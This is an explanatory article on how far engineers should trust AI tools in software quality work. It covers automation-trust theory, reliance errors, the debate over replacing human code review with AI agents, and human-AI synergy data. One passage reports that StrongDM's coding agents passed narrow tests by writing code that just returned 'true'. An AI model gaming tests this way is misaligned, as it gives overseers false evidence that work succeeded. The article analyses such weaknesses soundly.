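# Trust in AI Tools for Quality Engineering: Governance, Tooling and Expert Judgement

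## Quality engineering, automated checks and what it means to trust them

Quality engineering is the work of preventing, finding and judging defects throughout the development of a product, usually software, including the decision to release it. No engineer can try everything a modern program might do, so the work depends on automated checks. An automated check here means any tool result that serves as evidence of quality, such as a test run, a warning about a suspicious line of code, or an AI system's comment on a colleague's change.

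For a long time, engineers wrote the programs that ran those checks and could, in principle, read them line by line. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding tools, have changed that. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists requirements, architecture, implementation, testing, review, operations and maintenance among the activities these models increasingly support. One model may now write a piece of code, write its tests and summarise the results for the person who has to approve the release. The problem of trust in AI tools for quality engineering is how far that person should believe the summary, and how far they actually do.

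### The life of a software change

An online shop, for example, might want to give 10 per cent off any order of €50 or more. The change starts as a requirement, a statement of what the software should do. Even this short requirement leaves open whether the €50 includes delivery. In *SDAD* (2026), a scheme for building software from written specifications with the help of AI agents, the team settles such points first. It clarifies what the customer wants, removes inconsistencies and records the result in a specification that binds both customer and builders.

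AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) can take part from this point on. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) reports that current agents interpret requirements, propose ways to implement them, generate tests and modify existing code, but it still treats human review as essential. In the shop example, one reason for review is that an agent could assume that delivery counts towards the €50 and write tidy code in which nothing looks wrong.

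The code comes with tests, each of which runs the program on a known input and compares the result with an expected one. Bender's minimal example in *Testing Overview*, a chapter on Google's testing practice, has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and ends with a line stating that the result equals the expected value, −3. That line is the assertion, and the test fails if it is false. For the shop, one test might place an order of €100 and assert a total of €90. A better one would place an order of exactly €50, because if the programmer typed "more than" instead of "at least", the code would pass the €100 test but fail this one.

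Both are unit tests, which check one small piece of a program. Google favours them because they run quickly and give the same result each time, so developers can run them constantly while they work. As a rough guide, Bender suggests that 80 per cent of tests should be unit tests, 15 per cent should check a few components working together, and 5 per cent should check the whole system.

A test needs a source for the right answer, in this case that a €50 order should cost €45. Testers call this source the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. An assertion, a formal specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle. Where none of these is adequate, the final source is a person who knows the informal expectations of the field, such as someone at the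 shop who can say whether delivery counts. Some failures, such as a crash, need hardly any oracle. The paper describes nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically, but much less progress on deciding whether the outputs are right.

Teams often judge their tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Bender objects that coverage records only that a line ran. In the discount example, the €100 test alone may execute every line of the new code and still miss the mistake at €50. Higher coverage would not solve this problem. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, part of a standard guide to the profession's knowledge, describes testing as a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite range of possible executions.

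Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. Google's examples of what they can find include a calculation that overflows, a test that never runs, and a badly formed logging statement that would crash the program. A static analysis tool would probably miss the faulty discount, because "more than 50" is valid code even though it is the wrong rule.

Code review comes next. At Google, at least one other engineer must review every change before it enters the shared code, and the reviewer expects it to include tests. AI tools now comment on changes too, and *SDAD* leaves open whether humans or "verification agents" judge if a change conforms to architecture and coding policy. An agent may therefore review another agent's work well before a person sees the work or the review.

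The release gate comes last, and a change cannot pass it until stated checks or approvals are complete. In *SDAD*, agents produce test cases and deployment files in bulk, while the sign-off criteria stay explicit. After release, agents help sort problem reports, summarise logs and propose patches, but people remain responsible for keeping the live system stable.

Engineers have some reason to trust automated checks. Bender recounts that in 2005 the team behind the Google Web Server, which handles search queries, at one point had to withdraw more than 80 per cent of its releases because they contained bugs that affected users. Its technical lead then required tests with every change and had them run continuously. Within a year emergency releases fell by half, although the number of changes was at a record. This is one company's account of its own success, without a comparison group, but the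 drop was large, and more changes would normally have led to more emergency releases.

Much code never goes through such a process. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, each recalled one task they had used an AI tool for. The researchers reported running the code in 52.8 per cent of the accounts, using automated tests in 3 per cent and having another person review the code in 2 per cent. They were scientists, not quality engineers, and some may have done checks they did not mention. But when code has no tests and no second reader, the decision to accept it depends almost entirely on how much one person trusts the tool.

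### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers were studying that belief long before AI wrote any code, mostly in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring properly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it. A team that no longer reads its static-analysis warnings is an example of disuse. A manager who buys an AI reviewer and halves the human reviewers' time, without asking what problems they used to catch,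 is arguably an example of abuse.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as central to explaining whether an operator relies on automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, which for an automated check means accepting, rejecting or verifying the result.

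Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because people don't always act on their trust in a tool. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use it, but workload, lack of time, self-confidence or the effort of setup can change what people do. For example, an engineer may think highly of a test generator but not use it because configuring it takes an afternoon, or may doubt an AI summary but approve it anyway when short of time.

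Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Lee and See compared it with trust by plotting a person's trust against the automation's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Distrust lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

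Besides being right on average, trust needs what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large change in capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust, and specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the whole system. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who may happily rely on a language model for routine code but hesitate to let it write test cases. The developer's trust is calibrated if the model really is worse at tests.

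Software research has often ignored these distinctions. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that articles in the field rarely define trust, and that work on AI assistants tends to equate it with how often developers accept generated code. Some of that work had co-authors at companies with a commercial interest in adoption. Baltes and colleagues challenge this equation by pointing out that many developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Acceptance rates don't show whether developers believed the tool or were right to accept its code.

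O'Brien and colleagues' survey of scientists found a similar gap. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation of the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they reported making. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

Baltes and colleagues report that some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI system, on the grounds that trust involves the possibility of betrayal and software cannot betray. This makes little practical difference to quality engineering, because someone who prefers to speak only of reliance and reliability still has to decide whether a passing test report is enough reason to ship.

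### The four outcomes

Put the tool's result and the person's response together, and there are four possibilities.

| | Person accepts the result | Person rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same definitions and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well most of the time, but this is compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

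An automated check can err by passing something faulty or by flagging something sound, and Barr and colleagues note that a test oracle cannot in general avoid both. An engineer who accepts a false pass ships a defect, while one who accepts a false warning wastes time changing code that already worked. The consequences of under-reliance vary too. Dismissing a true warning may let a defect out, whereas doubting a true pass usually leads to an afternoon of needless retesting. A single over-reliance rate for a team therefore combines errors that hardly matter with errors that matter a great deal.

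An experiment on used-car prices, rather than software, shows why all four outcomes are worth counting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in 75 per cent of cases. In the simplest version, people accepted right advice in 50.8 per cent of all decisions and rejected it in 24.2 per cent. They accepted wrong advice in 14.1 per cent and rejected it in 10.9 per cent. They therefore rejected about a third of the right advice and accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Under-reliance was the more common error overall only because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

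Mishra and colleagues then gave another group more detailed advice, with separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and a written explanation for each. Correct decisions rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, but this seems to be mostly because people agreed more often with a tool that was usually right. They followed right advice more often (77.4 per cent of the time, up from 67.8) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8). The second change was small enough to be chance when the researchers compared all the versions of the display, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

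Automation bias and complacency are two of the ways people over-rely on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Suppose an engineer places a €50 order in the shop, sees no discount, notices that all the tests have passed and concludes that they must have mistyped something. Complacency is a failure of attention, as when the engineer never tries the order because the tests normally catch everything. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping and attention as central to both. It links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and automation bias to errors of both omission (missing a problem the tool did not flag) and commission (acting on wrong advice). Over-reliance can also occur without either, when an engineer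 examines a wrong result carefully and with an open mind but is still fooled by it.

The table treats agreement with a tool as reliance on it, but the engineer might have reached the same conclusion alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this problem with the usual measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids it by starting from the person's initial answer and defining over-reliance as abandoning a correct answer because of wrong advice. A software team could measure this only if its engineers wrote down their verdicts before opening the tool's report.

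A harder problem is knowing which row of the table applies. Three independent experts had settled the right answers for the used cars in advance, but nobody has done that on release day. The engineer can accept the result, reject it or spend more time verifying it, and may learn which row applied only when customers complain.

So most of the work of getting this decision right has to happen beforehand. It involves working out what makes the tool deserve trust, on which tasks and on what evidence, and what leads the people who use it to trust it the right amount.

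## The case for assisting experts, and the case for replacing them

Most accounts of quality engineering assume that an engineer approves the release. Some software companies no longer require this for routine changes, and at least one researcher argues that most others should follow. Much of the testing profession disagrees, holding that AI tools should assist expert engineers, who should still make the decision.

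### The argument for assistance

The profession's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests are only as good as the judgement of what matters that goes into them.
2. That judgement needs knowledge of the product's users, its risks and its field.
3. Someone must answer for the release.
4. Therefore, AI tools should inform an expert's decision, not make it.

TMAP, a testing method from the IT consultancy Sogeti, makes the case for assisting experts most fully. Its paper *The User as the Weakest Link* gives the example of an AI-generated test that checks whether a web form reports success but never tries malformed input or a failure in the systems behind it. Tests like this look thorough and raise the coverage figure, as the €100 order did in the online shop, so nobody looks for what they leave out. TMAP adds that a model cannot work out from code alone what matters in healthcare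 or finance, such as a regulatory limit. *Reclaiming the Role of the Engineer*, also from TMAP, concludes that AI should supply scale while people supply judgement, and that engineers "still own the outcomes".

The World Quality Report, a long-running industry survey, supports the same position. Its 2025–26 edition had more than 2,000 participants. According to a summary by Bhonde (2025), a senior director at Sogeti, testing teams remain responsible for every test case and decision even when AI produced the material, and AI amplifies knowledge of the field rather than replacing it. In TechRadar's *How AI is transforming the role of test engineers*, the chair of the testing committee at ETSI, a European standards body, accepts that AI can summarise logs and propose tests far faster than people, but denies that it can independently confirm that its tests are correct or aimed at the right risks.

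Most of these advocates have something to sell. Sogeti and its parent Capgemini sell testing and consulting services, and OpenText, the third publisher of the World Quality Report, sells testing software. ETSI does not sell testing services, but the chair's article recommends wider use of standards, which ETSI produces. A survey of people who work in testing also mainly shows what they believe about their own role, so it is weak evidence that releases go better when they make the decision.

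### The argument for replacement

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the strongest case on the other side, but addresses only one step, code review.

He starts with how much time code review takes and what it achieves. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. According to earlier studies at Microsoft, reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and seldom catch deep errors of logic. An AI agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function involved, then write a fix and rerun the tests at any hour.

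Monperrus argues that AI-written code makes human review even less useful. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a mistake that nobody would see without running the program or systematically tracing data through it. Reviewers get more of this code than they can read, so they approve it when it looks right and the tests pass. The review then delays the work while only appearing to check it. He would have a second, independent agent review the first one's work. People would see a summary and step in when the agents report uncertainty or when a change is risky enough.

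Even Monperrus keeps people for some decisions, including those about architecture with long-lived consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements nobody has given the agent. Since TMAP also expects AI to take over repetitive work, the two sides disagree mainly about the many ordinary changes in between.

Monperrus's evidence that agents are good enough is indirect. He cites SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects, on which the best agents now resolve more than 80 per cent of tasks. But fixing reported faults is a different task from noticing unreported ones. Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers, on changes with known defects, as research still to be done, and says that without it, claims that agents are better or worse rest on proxies. The same applies to the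 assumption that human reviewers catch more.

### Teams that have dropped human review

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, examined its records before changing its code review rules. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that, in one of the company's largest code repositories, people had approved over half of all changes without a comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes. Vercel then had a language model sort every change by risk. Changes that affect payments, security, authentication or data integrity still need human review, while changes to styling, documentation or tests can merge without it. Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

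This suggests that human review of low-risk changes catches very little. It does not show that skipping review is safer. Both reverts were in the reviewed group, but that would happen by chance about one time in five. Engineers could also still ask for a review, and may have done so for the trickier changes.

Vercel's results on high-risk changes give some support to both arguments. One change caused an incident during the trial. The model had marked it as high-risk, but a person reviewed and approved it. However, reviewers now had about 5 changes a week to read instead of 13, and the share of high-risk changes on which they raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent. Taking people off the easy changes may have made them better at reviewing the hard ones, which is close to what the case for assisting experts recommends.

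Other companies give similar reasons. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after it adopted coding agents. Engineers were writing much more code but merging only slightly more, so the company built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, AI now approves 19 per cent of changes with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that people did not have the time or mental capacity to review so much code properly, and that the company feared they would start approving it at a glance.

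StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has gone furthest. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team there that forbids people to write or review code. Early on, the team's AI agents passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". The team responded by writing scenarios that describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and it often stores them outside the code so that the agents can't see them. A language model then judges what fraction of the trial runs would probably have satisfied the customer. To allow thousands of runs an hour, the agents also built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other services that the product connects to.

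In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who had visited the team, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, an expensive but effective traditional method. He is less impressed by McCarthy's advice to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates, so his account shows that a team can work this way but is little evidence of the software's quality.

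A developer at the consultancy Atomic Object had a worse experience with a client's team that made human review optional. In *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, the developer recalls that the team agreed to keep asking people to look at risky changes and to invest in automated tests, but under pressure to deliver, it did neither for long. The AI reviewers were good at catching bugs but did not point out when someone had already solved the same problem elsewhere, and team members gradually lost track of each other's work. This is one person's recollection, and the same developer later found optional review more manageable in a small team that shared an office.

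### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people can keep up with AI-written code. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of changes merged per engineer within a year, with unlimited access to AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

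Over the same period, the total number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that people commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. People still approved roughly half of all changes without comment, so the number approved this way grew with the total.

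Developers reverted a slightly smaller share of changes as human review declined. If review had been preventing many serious faults, one would expect that share to have risen. This supports the replacement argument, since a company greatly reduced human review and nothing obviously broke.

But a revert rate counts a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and undoes the change rather than patching it. The shop would probably correct its €50 discount by editing one line, so the original mistake would not be counted. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and that a growing number of changes dilutes it. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that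 quality did not suddenly collapse, but do not rule out slower damage.

Much of the other good news uses similar measures. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports a one-third fall in rollbacks, in which Google restores an earlier version of its software after a problem. Intercom reports that downtime from faulty code changes, a measure closer to what users experience, fell by 35 per cent while the number of deployments doubled. But many other things changed at Intercom in those months, and its chief technology officer had set a target of doubling productivity within a year. He and colleagues do not name their company, which could be Intercom, so the two accounts cannot safely be counted as independent evidence.

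Human review has declined well beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The amount reviewers wrote fell more sharply. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the rest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

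### Does the judgement have to come from a person?

StrongDM's experience supports the premise that tests depend on a judgement of what matters. Its agents kept writing useless code that passed the tests until people wrote better descriptions of what a customer needs. The team stopped reading code but still decided what counted as working software.

TMAP's explanation of why this judgement must be human is dated. It holds that most generative models recognise patterns without understanding, and so cannot reason about why a test matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that in 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad on newly written problems, which is hard to describe as matching patterns without reasoning. The paper also lists areas where people still have the advantage, such as long tasks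 that require high reliability, but many of its figures are from 2025 or earlier, and it notes that these advantages have been shrinking. A case for experts that rests on AI's current failings will need frequent revision.

The part of TMAP's argument that still holds is more about information than intelligence. A model cannot work out by reasoning whether the shop wants delivery to count towards the €50 if nobody has told it, and neither can a human tester. Once someone writes the rule down, a tool can apply it. Intercom's engineers write guidance about their product for the AI reviewer, which once flagged a harmless-looking one-line text change because the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Intercom doubts that any human reviewer would have noticed this without having worked on that rule very recently. Judging a release requires knowledge of the field, but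 the expert who supplies it doesn't need to examine every change.

A widely reported figure from Google DeepMind is only limited evidence that people remain necessary. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the laboratory reported in October that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of its working code, but that about 88 per cent of changes still needed human input. Staff handed the other 12 per cent or so entirely to agents, up from 7.5 per cent in April. The 88 per cent figure describes how the laboratory currently divides its work, and does not show how many of those changes would have failed without a person. Even so, people at DeepMind check every change before release, including those that agents wrote alone.

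### Where developers refuse to let AI decide

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work, what they did not want it to handle, and why. 448 developers gave answers detailed enough to analyse. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a five-level scale, from no AI involvement to full automation.

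The median answer was that AI may produce the work, but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. In about three-quarters of answers, developers gave AI that much freedom or less. In 10 per cent, they would let AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and in 16 per cent, they would let it act with minimal human involvement. Developers were most protective of mentoring, communication and design. They were more willing to give AI freedom in testing, review and security than in coding itself, which conflicts with the view that quality work naturally belongs to humans. Still, most wanted the final say in code review and in choosing which tests to run, though they were happy to delegate generating tests and scanning for security problems.

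Some of their reasons were doubts about AI's judgement or its grasp of context, but others were unrelated to its ability. One developer wanted to keep writing code because it was enjoyable, and another said that approving a change "puts my name on it". Developers were less willing to let AI produce the work at all when they felt more accountable for a task, and less willing to let it decide without their approval when they identified more with the task. Demanding tasks made them more willing to let AI decide, so they may be most tempted to stop checking when the work is hardest.

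The survey records preferences at one company, which sells AI coding tools and encourages their use. It does not test whether the arrangement most developers prefer produces better software.

### Reasons that do not depend on AI being weaker

Accountability is a reason for people to judge releases however good AI reviewers become, because someone has to face the customer whose data leaked. Another argument, that people understand risks better than a model does, weakens each time the models improve.

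Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the main problem with StrongDM's method is that it is unclear who is responsible if the access software fails because of an error no person saw. Monperrus replies that companies already let automated tests and security scanners block a release without a named person behind each verdict, and that the same rules could govern AI reviewers. He has a point. At Intercom, for example, the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to withdraw it, whoever or whatever approved it. Accountability therefore requires a responsible person, but it does not by itself require that person to read every line, although the law or company rules might.

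Some decisions also belong to people because they are choices about what the product should be. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, says questions such as "Should we even build this?" remain human tasks because AI cannot answer them. A better reason is that the tool has no authority to decide. A very good model might detect the ambiguity in the discount rule before anyone else does, but the shop has to resolve it because the shop's money is at stake.

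A human reviewer can also be useful by making different mistakes from an AI. The Stanford commentary warns that an AI builder and an AI judge may share blind spots, in which case the judge's check adds little. A human could still catch errors that both miss, even if the human is less accurate on average. Monperrus accepts this danger and suggests using several different models, but lists as an open question whether one agent can reliably find another's errors. A human check loses its advantage if the reviewer simply follows the tool.

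The conclusion that an expert should decide therefore follows from these premises only if we also assume that the expert's decision improves on the tool's. Experiments can measure that improvement, but a company often can't measure it from its own records. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without a written comment. Some of them may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, but the approval log would look the same if they had never opened the file.

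## When an expert with an AI tool outperforms either alone

Experiments can compare a person using an AI tool with the person alone and with the tool alone. Augmentation means that the person does better with the tool than without it. Synergy means that the person and the tool together do better than either alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two experiments in which seeing an AI system's predictions made people more accurate, though the combination outperformed the AI alone in only one. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. The second experiment had the same design and an equally accurate AI, but people classified images of birds. They were right 81 per cent of the time alone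 and 90 per cent with the AI.

Much of the dispute about who should approve a software release depends on which of these cases quality engineering resembles. People who want AI to assist experts tend to argue that testers do better work with AI than without it. This claim about augmentation doesn't answer Monperrus, who would compare the assisted engineer with AI agents working alone. If the agents alone make fewer mistakes than the engineer and the agents together, the case for keeping the engineer would have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as accountability.

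### What the experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments that each tested a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons, or effects. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error rates or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g.

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. For example, suppose testers working alone find 10 of 20 planted bugs on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and testers with an AI tool find 12. The difference is 2, so g is about 0.5. A positive g here means that the pair did better than the baseline.

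On average, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the person was better, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a tool.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. An October 2026 update by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text, code or images. It draws 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The pairs beat people alone by a g of 0.53, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70 per cent of unaided people if scores follow a bell curve. Only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, compare the pairs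 with the better of the person and the AI. On that comparison the pairs did worse, with a g of −0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results brought it to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

Two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, on different generations of AI, therefore both show that AI usually helps people, but that adding a person usually doesn't help when the AI is already better. This is good evidence against assuming that human approval makes a decision more accurate. The averages are a weaker guide to any particular job, because about 94 per cent of the variation in the update's synergy results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Some pairs did much better than the average and some much worse. The test also tends to understate synergy slightly, because the higher of two noisy scores, used as the baseline, tends to be a little too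 high.

The 2024 review found only three experiments that fixed in advance which parts of the task the person and the AI would each handle, too few to draw a conclusion. In the update, dividing the work was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. The researchers treat this result as a hypothesis to test. They examined many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

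An unusual weakness of the update is that AI agents carried it out. They searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. At each of three stages, the researchers checked 30 papers and an agent built on a different company's model rechecked 30 papers. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same errors. The best reason to believe the result is probably that it matches the one people reached by hand in 2024. The update also excludes work that has not yet passed peer review, so many of the AI systems in it are likely to be well behind current ones.

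### Counting who was right

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) offers a way to find out why one pair succeeds and another fails, which an average doesn't explain. The person must give an answer, then see the AI's answer, then make a final decision. Three digits record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the original answer.

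Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies. The table gives the counts for two of them. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the other, endoscopists diagnosed lesions of the colon and rectum from video clips with advice from a real AI.

| Pattern | Person at first | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
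|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

Suppose first that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows their shared answer. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur, and only disagreements can make the pair better or worse than either member. For synergy, the pair must outperform both the AI and the unaided person. It outperforms the AI only if the person overrules the AI correctly more often than incorrectly, so that 101 outnumbers 010. It outperforms the unaided person only if the person defers to the AI correctly more often than incorrectly,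 so that 011 outnumbers 100.

People do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, so the general condition has to include the other two patterns. It follows from subtracting one total from another:

- The final decision is right in 001 + 011 + 101 + 111.
- The AI is right in 010 + 011 + 110 + 111.
- The person is right at first in 100 + 101 + 110 + 111.

Subtracting the AI's total from the final total removes 011 and 111, which appear in both. What remains is (101 + 001) − (010 + 110), and the pair beats the AI if this is positive. Subtracting the person's total in the same way leaves (011 + 001) − (100 + 110), and the pair beats the unaided person if this is positive. Campagner and colleagues write the same two conditions as:

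101 − 010 > 110 − 001

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

The right-hand side is the net number of correct decisions lost by departing from shared answers. It is zero if nobody ever does so.

In the knee study, the pair made 46 fewer correct decisions out of 1,548 than the AI alone would have, since (202 + 1) − (238 + 11) = −46. The pair was right 77 per cent of the time, against the AI's 80 per cent. It made 15 more correct decisions than the unaided radiologists, since (46 + 1) − (21 + 11) = 15, a gain of about one percentage point. The study therefore shows slight augmentation and no synergy.

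For the endoscopists, the comparison with the AI gives (954 + 245) − (251 + 173) = 775, and the comparison with their own first answers gives (827 + 245) − (540 + 173) = 359. They were right 77 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 80 per cent, so the pair achieved synergy. Some of the gain may not have come from the AI's advice. In 418 cases an endoscopist dropped an answer that the AI shared, for a net gain of 72 correct decisions. Some of that gain may come from looking at a case twice.

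Three of the seven studies showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. The gap was small in a study of spinal X-rays, where the clinicians scored 79 per cent, the AI 78 per cent and the two together 88 per cent. In the four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, although seven studies are too few to be conclusive. Both studies with a real AI showed synergy, compared with only one of the five that used a simulated AI. Simulated mistakes may be harder to recognise than real ones, or the difference may be a coincidence.

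### Why a better tool is harder to improve on

Campagner and colleagues call the failure in those four studies a "dominance trap". A strong AI prevents synergy if the expert cannot pick out the few cases where it is wrong. They suggest that people come to rely too much on such a tool and stop correcting it.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation, at least for these studies, which is that the experts overrode the AI too freely. The radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times, but kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one 238 times. The other three failures look similar. Clinicians reading heart traces, for example, gave up a right answer 12 times and kept a wrong one 102 times.

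The trap can arise from arithmetic alone. In a hypothetical example, an engineer judges 80 per cent of code changes correctly and works with an AI reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the engineer's. The table shows how they would disagree over 1,000 changes.

| AI reviewer's accuracy | AI right, engineer wrong | AI wrong, engineer right | How selective the engineer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
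| 80% | 160 | 160 | 1 |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 24.75 |

The last column shows how many times more likely the engineer must be to overrule the AI when it is wrong than when it is right for the pair just to match the AI alone. As the AI improves, it is right in a larger share of its disagreements with the engineer. An engineer who improves the results of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time may therefore, with the same skill and care, worsen the results of one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

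The medical studies give some idea of how selectively experts overrule an AI. When the endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they overruled it in 64 per cent of cases when it was wrong and 23 per cent when it was right, a ratio of about 2.7. That ratio would be high enough to improve on the 90 per cent reviewer in the table but not the 95 per cent one. The radiologists mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI advised, with figures of 91 and 84 per cent and a ratio of only 1.1.

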